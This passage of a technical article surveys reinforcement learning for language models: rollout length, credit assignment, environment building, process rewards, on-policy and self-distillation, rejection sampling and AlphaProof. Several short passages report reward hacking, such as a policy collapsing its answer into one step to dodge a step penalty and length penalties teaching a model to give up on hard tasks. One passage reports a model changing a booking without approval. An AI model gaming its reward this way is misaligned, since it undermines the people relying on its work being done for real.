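| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
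| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A competitive coding rollout takes over half an hour in a single turn, so long reasoning alone can make a rollout slow. In software engineering, much of the time comes from repeated exchanges with the environment, at roughly 22 seconds per turn.

Small error rates add up over so many turns. If each of 249 turns carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the policy can't undo, only 8% of attempts succeed. Halving the error rate raises that to 29%. Real agents often recover from mistakes, but the calculation shows why a modest gain in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks.

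Length also makes it harder to work out which actions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the policy chooses between two options at turn 40, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with one and 30% with the other. In a group of eight attempts, four with each option, the better option has more successes in 60% of groups and the worse one in 17%, with ties in the rest. If both options led to success 40% of the time, one would still look better than the other in 72% of groups. An attempt with 249 turns contains many such choices, and the update reinforces whatever happened to occur in the successful attempts.

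More attempts reduce this noise. With 50 attempts for each option, the worse one comes out ahead less than 2% of the time. But each attempt may take an hour or more.

Attempts also finish at different times, which is a problem if the trainer waits for a whole batch. If 1% of attempts take five hours, a batch of 144 has a 76% chance of including at least one of them. Counting slow attempts as failures would save time, but it would also train the policy to avoid the long work that hard tasks require. In asynchronous training, the system keeps starting new attempts and updating the weights while slow attempts finish, so the policy can change partway through a long attempt.

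Developers often use one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the difference were 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the probability of a 5,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 148. Lambert lists this mismatch among the main difficulties of current training because exact corrections break down on long outputs. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reports that Microsoft AI built its own training system, Rocket, for runs of weeks or months. Microsoft AI says small mismatches compound over runs of that length.

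Penalizing length to save computing can teach a model to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a full attempt succeeds 30% of the time, for a reward of 1, but uses enough tokens to incur a penalty of 0.4. Its average reward is −0.1, so giving up at once is better unless the success rate rises above 40%. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, quotes Reflection's technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, as saying that a model trained this way "will just learn to not solve the task." Antonoglou says a very large amount of reinforcement learning solved the problem for Beam.

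### The scale of current training

Lambert estimates that current agent training uses about a million environments, which is close to Beam's pool of nearly a million tasks. Beam's 100 million rollouts in four weeks work out to roughly 100 per task and more than 40 finished per second. If the average rollout took an hour, about 150,000 would have to run at once.

Training on long tasks requires many ordinary processors to run the environments' code, tests and databases, in addition to the GPUs that run the model. Marshall reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computer environments in which agents work, including those for evaluations and experiments. At peak usage, the company ran 883,006 virtual processors in 23 clusters.

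GPUs spend 70–90% of their time producing rollouts in modern runs, according to LMSYS's *ROCm Support for Miles* (2026), which promotes a training framework for AMD chips. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a sandbox system for agents and a rollout service designed to survive interruptions and faults. The V4 models can handle a million tokens of text at once, so an attempt with 249 turns could use about 4,000 tokens per turn, including tool output.

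### Building environments

Code repositories are a natural source of environments because their histories contain solved tasks. To build an environment, a developer restores the code to its state before a past bug fix and uses the bug report as the task. The tests that programmers added with the fix become the grader. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, works this way. The tests may be too narrow, since programmers wrote them to check one particular fix.

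Business software rarely leaves such a record, so people or models have to write the tasks. Microsoft and Toloka, a data company, made ThinkingBox-Bench. According to the benchmark's paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), they started with templates that each had a practical goal, tools, policy rules and a result that a program could check. They then added records and wrote tests for each task. Finally, they ran every task and removed those with broken tools, inconsistent records, ambiguous goals or conversations that repeatedly failed to end.

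A company can also use its own product as a training environment. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes training a coding model further in an Excel environment to teach it spreadsheet tools and workflows. Models can produce tasks cheaply too, for example by putting bugs into working code, and in some methods the model being trained invents its own tasks.

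Flaws can survive human screening, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, where the audit later found tests that accepted incorrect fixes. How much a flaw matters for training depends on the rewards it produces. An unreliable environment can do more harm than one that always fails, which wastes computing but doesn't change the weights. If a server times out in 40% of attempts, an easy task appears to have a 60% success rate. A filter for moderate difficulty then keeps the task, and the policy learns from random failures. To avoid this, Microsoft replaced groups of attempts that had system errors instead of scoring the errors as wrong answers.

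Running a short business task is cheap. Based on Microsoft's estimates, one attempt at a ThinkingBox-Bench task by Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, cost about 9 cents at list prices. That covers only the agent's tokens, not the simulated user, the judge or the machines that run the environment. At this rate, the 7,200 attempts scheduled for Microsoft's main training run would have cost about $660. Writing and checking the tasks for a run of this size probably costs more than that.

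### Keeping tasks within reach

Before training, Microsoft had GPT-5.4 attempt each candidate task to check that it was solvable. This step catches broken tasks, but it can also remove sound ones that are too hard for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.8-27B then tried each task several times. From k successes in n tries, Microsoft estimated a range of plausible values for the model's success rate p:

$$p\sim\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(k+\tfrac12,\;n-k+\tfrac12\right)$$

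Microsoft divided the possible success rates into five bands and assigned each task to the band most likely to contain its true success rate. It kept tasks in the three middle bands, which together cover 8% to 90%. For example, a task with three successes in eight attempts has a 54% chance of a true rate between 8% and 40%, so Microsoft keeps it. A task with no successes has about a 76% chance of a true rate below 8%, so Microsoft drops it, but one success would be enough to keep it.

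The final pool had 187 tasks. Even within these limits, many groups give no signal because all their attempts earn the same reward. At a success rate of 8%, for example, all eight attempts in a group fail 51% of the time. Some tasks also become too easy as the policy improves. Microsoft therefore replaced groups with identical rewards during training.

### Training on database checks

Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO for 50 steps, each with 18 groups of eight attempts, and no KL penalty. The training tasks had different tools, data structures, business areas and policies from the benchmark's. Microsoft then ran the original and trained models 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks:

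| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Average success rose in all five business areas, by about 4 points in retail and up to 14.5 in online banking. On the room-change task, the original model changed the room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. The trained model never changed the booking or payments, and in 19 attempts all the records were correct.

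The number of tasks passed every time nearly tripled, but the underlying change was less dramatic, because fairly small gains on tasks the model already did well can raise this count a lot. A task with a 90% success rate has a 12% chance of 20 straight passes, while one with a 97% success rate has a 54% chance. The trained model overtook GPT-6 Astra's average success rate of 58.3%, but Astra passed 231 tasks every time.

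The number of tasks passed at least once fell by seven, which could be chance, since a model that solves a task 5% of the time fails 20 attempts in a row 36% of the time. Microsoft considers the overall pattern consistent with sharpening, in which training makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

Smaller runs, which trained only a small set of added weights, also raised success, from 32.9% to 53.2% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 5.7% to 13.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the gains are unlikely to be specific to one run. But Microsoft reports no comparison with a model trained on the same tasks with a different reward, so it is unclear how much the database check contributed. The training and test tasks also shared a framework, a style and a way of simulating users, and Microsoft did not measure transfer to unrelated kinds of agent work.

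Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has reported gains from further training models that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, further with an emphasis on long tasks. Its score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a smaller gain for the stronger Kimi K3, from 44.2% to 50.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, the score rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, still less than half of the 55.8% that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached.

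## Feedback on steps and tokens

In the date-library repair, a single outcome reward gave the faulty edit as much credit as the correct one. A denser signal could separate the two. The density of a signal is the number of separate judgements that one rollout receives. For a solution of 2,000 tokens in 20 steps, the common signals compare as follows:

| Signal | Judgements | What it can single out |
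|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | Nothing within the rollout |
| Written feedback | 1 message | Whatever the message mentions |
| Process reward | 20 | A step |
| Teacher's token probabilities | 2,000 | A token |

Written feedback is hard to place on a scale of density. An error message is a single judgement, but it can identify the line that failed, and some methods turn it into a separate signal for every token. Denser feedback is not necessarily more accurate, since 2,000 judgements can all be wrong in the same way.

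### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to judge each step of a solution. In the best-known early test, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people mark steps in a model's mathematics solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labels they trained on stopped at the first mistake in each solution. They mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because those were sure to contain a step the reward model had misjudged.

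The trained model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 17%.

Lightman and colleagues compared this model with an outcome reward model, which learned only to predict whether the final answer was right. A fixed model generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The process model's selection was correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and it outperformed the outcome model regardless of how many solutions were generated. On 234 questions from newer exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%.

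The two large models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical solutions, with the large process model providing the labels instead of humans. Step labels again produced better scorers. But the researchers did not use the scorers to train the model that wrote the solutions. They only tested choosing among finished answers, and a policy trained against a scorer has many more chances to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

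Human labels are expensive, so later work estimated the value of a step automatically. The software cuts a solution off partway, has the policy finish it several times, and records how often the continuations reach the known answer. If three of four continuations succeed from just before a step and one of four succeeds from just after it, the step scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Developers can use these scores directly as rewards or as labels for a process reward model.

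DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, DeepSeek dropped them partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also held that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline.

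Other experiments support the worry about hacking. In one setup in *Stop Summation* (2025), the reward calculation penalized answers with more steps, and the policy learned to write its whole answer as one step. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the reward from a process reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

Scores computed from continuations are harder to fool, because a checker grades each continuation, but they require generating many more tokens. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many in 1,668 training runs on six small models. They cut each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each point. These continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. That fits a continuation being half as long as an answer on average, since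 the 20 continuations would then use ten times as many tokens as the answer itself.

| Comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Step scores against plain GRPO |
|---|---|
| Equal number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Equal training time | −7.8 points |
| Equal number of generated tokens | −14.3 points |

With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates and the version with step scores made 50. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and wrote at most 768 tokens per answer. Singh and colleagues therefore leave open whether step scores would be worthwhile on tasks with hundreds of turns, where it is much harder to tell which action mattered.

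As of late 2026, step scores can improve an individual update, but it is not clear that they justify the resources they require in training. Some researchers are trying to make the scores more reliable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that uses formal verification tools to train step judges, and proposes replacing the learned judge with programmed checks wherever software can test a step.

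### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them. If the student later writes its own answer and makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it did not see in training, and the errors compound.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer. The teacher then processes that answer once, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence,

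$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

where π_θ is the student and π_T the teacher. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. At a position with three possible tokens, the signals might be:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
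| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.25 |

The update makes A more likely if the student wrote A, and makes B less likely, with a signal about three times as strong, if it wrote B. Averaging the signals, weighted by the student's probabilities, and reversing the sign gives the divergence at this position, 0.92.

The divergence is called "reverse" because the average uses the student's probabilities, whereas off-policy distillation uses the teacher's. A token that the student almost never writes therefore produces almost no signal, even if the teacher strongly favors it. So developers usually begin with some off-policy training, which can show the student text it would not have produced.

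The company Thinking Machines popularized the method with *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which illustrates the signal with a question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin the misleading lines of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from that reasoning.

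On-policy distillation is attractive mostly because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after off-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

In the company's own test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 worked answers scored 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. By extrapolation, off-policy training would have needed about 2 million answers to reach 70%. It would have used 9 times as much computing as on-policy distillation, or 30 times as much if one counts the computing a teacher model needs to write the answers.

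A second experiment compared the method with reinforcement learning more directly. The company trained a base model on mathematics for 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in under ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. That figure excludes the reinforcement learning that was needed to discover what to copy.

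The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. After training on internal company documents, a chat model answered 36% of questions about them correctly, up from 18%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original chat model raised that score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

### Merging specialists

Training one model on many kinds of task at once can improve one skill while damaging another. Several developers now use reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each field, then distill all the specialists into one student. For each prompt, the specialist in that field serves as the teacher.

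*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this recipe for a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. After supervised fine-tuning, Xiaomi trained specialists in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. In the last stage, the student's advantage was the log ratio from the teacher plus, by default, a weighted GRPO-style outcome advantage.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
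|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of twelve tests, usually by less than a point. Xiaomi concludes that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but in web research the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. In creative writing, where the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, the student lost almost 4 points.

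For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced its earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. It also stopped scoring only the token that the student sampled. In the three-token example, that method estimates a divergence of 0.92 as −1.10, 3.40 or 0.25, depending on which token is sampled. According to DeepSeek, this noise often made training unstable, so it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. The vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, too many to store the probabilities for every teacher. DeepSeek saved each teacher's last internal state and recomputed the probabilities when needed.

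*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merger of twelve specialists, with the divergence as the entire objective. On-policy distillation may not be essential, however. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation did as well, and simply merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains.

### What the student fails to learn

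A student model can match its teachers on the tasks they taught and still get worse on others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained for chat and reasoning. They trained specialist teachers from it on mathematics datasets, then distilled them back into the original model. The students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on tests close to the training data, but scored below the original model on harder competition problems.

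Part of the loss came from the teachers, whose own scores on hard problems had fallen by 11.4 points on average. Students with one such teacher lost 8.6 points. Students taught by Qwen3-32B, which was better than they were on most of the tests, still ended 3.0 points below their starting level on the harder problems. Overall, the losses ranged from 2% to 16% of the starting score.

Combining skills was also difficult. One student model learned from a coding teacher and a long-document teacher, and improved on tests of both skills. But on coding questions about long documents, it stayed at 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

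When Wang and colleagues kept the 32-billion-parameter teacher but replaced a tenth of the grade-school problems with more varied mathematics, the student beat its starting scores on all five tests. This suggests that the range of prompts limits what the signal covers, since the teacher can correct only what the student writes in response to them. Real training runs use far more varied prompts, so the losses there may be smaller. Distillation also did less damage than reinforcement learning, which it usually replaces. Students with several teachers lost 11.2 points on the harder problems, compared with 15.7 for models trained by reinforcement learning on the same mixtures of tasks.

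A stronger teacher can even produce smaller gains. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. A sibling model of the same size, improved by reinforcement learning, produced large gains, while a 7-billion-parameter model with higher test scores produced almost none. The sibling's strongest corrections fell on the openings of sentences and on phrases that direct the reasoning, while the larger model's fell more on technical content inside sentences.

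The loop can also break down, because each update changes what the student writes next. Hong and colleagues found that a weak student can pick up the teacher's local habits without being able to carry them through, and then drift into incoherent text, where the teacher's probabilities are little help. Off-policy training beforehand made later on-policy training much more productive, even when it had barely raised accuracy itself. A low reverse KL means that the teacher finds each token likely given the text before it, which is why Thinking Machines calls the measure "unhackable", but it doesn't ensure that the whole answer is good.

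### Learning from an error message

A strong teacher isn't always available, least of all for the strongest models. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a small example. The model is asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model then processes its original answer again, this time with the feedback in the prompt. Most token probabilities hardly change, but those that set the end of the range drop sharply. The signal is

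$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where f is the feedback. The teacher writes nothing new, so the extra cost is small. The feedback can be an error message, a failed test, or a correct solution that the model found in another attempt at the same question. Error messages are useful even when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO learns nothing.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on recent programming-contest problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generated answers. In science and tool-use tasks without written feedback, where the only extra information was the model's own correct solutions, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. GRPO scored higher on some tasks, including biology questions.

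The gain came from both the information and the density. When the researchers averaged the token signals into one number per answer, the method still beat GRPO, but by less. The kind of feedback mattered too:

| Extra information for the teacher | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
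| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Showing the teacher the original attempt made it stick too closely to what the student had already tried.

The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It clearly beat GRPO on larger models, did only slightly better on small ones, and did worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also needs some stability. When it changed fully with every update, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, but a teacher that slowly followed the student reached 49–51%.

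In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the policy receives a written critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes answers of that quality more likely on the first attempt. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies self-distillation to agents, using a teacher that judges each recorded action with access to its result.

### Reinforcement learning or imitation

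On-policy distillation uses the machinery of reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, write both as the same update, except that in distillation each token has its own advantage. The effect on the weights also falls in between. Supervised fine-tuning left 8% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged, on-policy distillation 52%, and reinforcement learning 77%. (The fine-tuning run started from the base model and the other two from the fine-tuned one, so the first figure isn't strictly comparable.)

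However, the objective is imitation, so with a fixed teacher the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. The student isn't rewarded for being right where the teacher is wrong. It may still outscore a teacher on a particular test, because the match is never exact and the student may learn from several teachers.

Adding an outcome reward changes the student's target. Thinking Machines notes that its method takes a one-line change to a reinforcement learning program with a KL penalty, replacing the frozen copy with the teacher. If the task reward is kept, the best policy multiplies the teacher's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), as it did the frozen copy's. At β = 0.5, a teacher that is right 60% of the time would lead to a student that is right 92% of the time. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives this improvement over the teacher as the purpose of the outcome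 reward in MiMo-V2.5, a later Xiaomi model. Xiaomi also proposes sending the merged student back through specialist training to produce better teachers for the next round.

In self-distillation, the target can change because each test result adds new information and the teacher improves along with the student. Hübotter and colleagues found that the student's final accuracy was well above the teacher's initial accuracy, even though the teacher could see the feedback.

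Wang and colleagues compared imitation and reward in a controlled arithmetic task. A very small model learned two operations separately and then had to combine them. Students distilled from teachers trained by reinforcement learning improved quickly but leveled off at 80–90% accuracy on the combinations. A model trained on both operations by reinforcement learning, after a short supervised warm-up, improved more slowly but eventually overtook the students.

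## Training on a model's own checked answers

Distillation copies a teacher. A model can also imitate its own answers, provided that something outside the model selects the ones worth imitating. One round works as follows:

1. The current model writes one or more answers to each question in a fixed set.
2. An outside check, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker, passes or fails each answer.
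3. Developers discard the failures, a step called rejection sampling, and use the remaining answers for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
4. The resulting model writes the answers for the next round.

A single round is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In expert iteration, an older, related loop, the model searches for better answers than it would write without searching, and then learns to imitate them.

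### Why this is reinforcement learning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, show that the loop approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. For a question x with reference answer y*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z,\hat y\mid x)\big]$$

where z is the model's reasoning and ŷ its answer. The first factor is the reward, so failed attempts contribute nothing, and each correct one counts as much as an ordinary fine-tuning example.

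In the earlier group of two correct answers and six wrong ones, rejection sampling gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer 0, where GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58. On fresh samples, the two methods push the policy in the same average direction on that question, because subtracting the average reward doesn't bias the gradient. But rejection sampling typically takes many steps on one batch of answers from an old policy, while GRPO keeps drawing new ones.

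If fine-tuning reproduced the selected answers perfectly, the new model would have the old model's distribution restricted to answers that pass the check. If the only two correct methods made up 3% and 1% of the old model's answers, they would make up 75% and 25% of the new model's. A method that the old model never used would still be missing.

### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They then fine-tuned the model on the attempts that reached the right answer. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original model to limit overfitting.

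The model stops improving in this loop when it can't solve any new training questions. To get past this, the researchers showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to it, which they called rationalization. For example, when the question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint marked "grocery cart" as correct. They then removed the hint from the training text, so it read as if the model had reasoned without it.

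| Test | Fine-tuned to answer directly | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The CommonsenseQA result nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large. Hints raised the share of training questions with usable reasoning from 70% to 87% on CommonsenseQA, but only from 25% to 29% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the researchers ran 36 rounds without hints and 10 more with them.

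The loop needs some correct answers to start with. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition. Another problem is that random guesses pass the check 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that when STaR improves a model's accuracy, it often makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop, ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. They kept at most ten correct answers per problem and, like Zelikman and colleagues, restarted fine-tuning from the base model each round. They dropped the hints, which in early tests had produced many more correct answers reached through wrong reasoning.

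Accuracy rose by about 6 points on both sets. On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model reached 41.0% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. A single round with three times as many answers reached 40.3%, so sampling from the improved model helped slightly. On programming, test results got worse in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting to the small set of training problems.

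Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions to about 5,000 MATH questions, one per question, also gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's solutions are closer to text it would write anyway.

### The drift toward easy problems

With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 20% of the time yields at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the figure is only 8%. For 100 problems at each of three success rates, eight attempts per problem give on average:

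| Success rate | Problems with a usable answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 640 |
| 20% | 83 | 160 |
| 1% | 8 | 8 |

The hardest third of the problems supplies 1% of the training data. Real datasets are also skewed toward easier problems. *DART-Math* (2024) found that a popular dataset built by rejection sampling had lost over half of the hardest MATH problems.

Keeping only one correct answer per problem raises the hardest third's share to about 4%. A cap like the one in ReST-EM stops easy problems from dominating, but it can't supply answers that the model never found, while more attempts can. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer. *DART-Math* reports that with enough attempts, models found correct answers to over 99% of the problems in a MATH test set. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026)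 increases the number of attempts in stages, for example from 2 to 10 to 100, as it narrows to harder problems. *HS-STaR* (2025) instead moves the sampling budget to problems at the edge of the model's ability, which were the most useful for training.

Making extra attempts at hard problems requires a strict checker. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, most of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many the model writes. Even a perfect answer key can accept answers reached by bad reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) therefore also filters correct answers by the quality of their reasoning, which worked better than training on unfiltered correct answers.

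### Rejection sampling in current recipes

Developers now mostly use rejection sampling to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as they did for Beam, or to turn the outputs of a model trained that way into fine-tuning data, as in the third stage of DeepSeek-R1.

How much the full reinforcement learning algorithm adds depends partly on how often the loop draws new answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that sampling new answers as the policy changes and training only on the correct ones matched or beat PPO. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled answers to counting puzzles only once, from a 4-billion-parameter base model. Chaudhry used the best of nine settings for rejection sampling on each set of prompts but did not tune GRPO.

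| Training on 73 puzzles the base model sometimes solved | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Three rounds of fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's much fresher samples, its use of failures, or both; the experiment doesn't separate them. Most of GRPO's advantage was on hard puzzles. In the run on a mixed set, hard puzzles made up 34 of the 100 puzzles but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for fine-tuning. These results cover one kind of puzzle and one small model.

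Running both methods on the same questions can also be wasteful. *PhysProver* (2026) reports no clear further gain from GRPO after rejection sampling on the same physics theorems, and notes that developers usually use different prompts for the two stages.

### AlphaProof

The loop's strongest result comes from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, which provides one of the strictest checks. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

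The first obstacle was a shortage of problems in Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 by hand, and the team used these to train a version of Google's Gemini model as a translator. They improved it with a loop like STaR's, in which AlphaProof checked new translations by proving them equivalent to trusted ones. The translator turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each. It translated only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems correctly on the first try. Mistranslations matter much less for this training than for grading answers to the original problems, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

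A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of a proof, proposes next steps and estimates how many remain. It started from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Training then alternated between search and learning:

- In the search phase, the system tries the proposed steps in Lean and builds a tree of partial proofs, spending more effort on promising branches. If one step splits the goal into several parts, it has to prove them all.
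- In the learning phase, the network trains on the steps of completed proofs and disproofs. Failed attempts don't contribute. Every batch also contains 10% human proofs from Mathlib.

Search can find proofs that the network would rarely write in a single attempt, and training on those proofs makes the network more likely to produce their steps later. The trained network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 search simulations, and earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

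AlphaProof also counters the drift toward easy problems. It prioritizes new problems and those it solves only some of the time over those it always or never solves, and it allows more search after each failure.

For the hardest problems, the team ran the loop again during the test. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them.

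| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems, excluding geometry | Putnam (university contest) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison scored 5.3% on the Putnam problems. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. The two it didn't solve were both in combinatorics. Another system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score and the first medal-level result by an AI. Experts had translated the problems by hand, and each proof took two to three days of training on variants.

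AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 chip-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000. It shows how well the loop can work with a reliable check, a huge supply of problems and a strong search, but few other fields have all three.

### The objection from model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that models deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the last. They first lose rare content, and later their output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data. Applied to this loop, the argument has three premises:

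1. Each model trains on text that an earlier model wrote.
2. A finite sample leaves out some rare content.
3. Nothing puts that content back.

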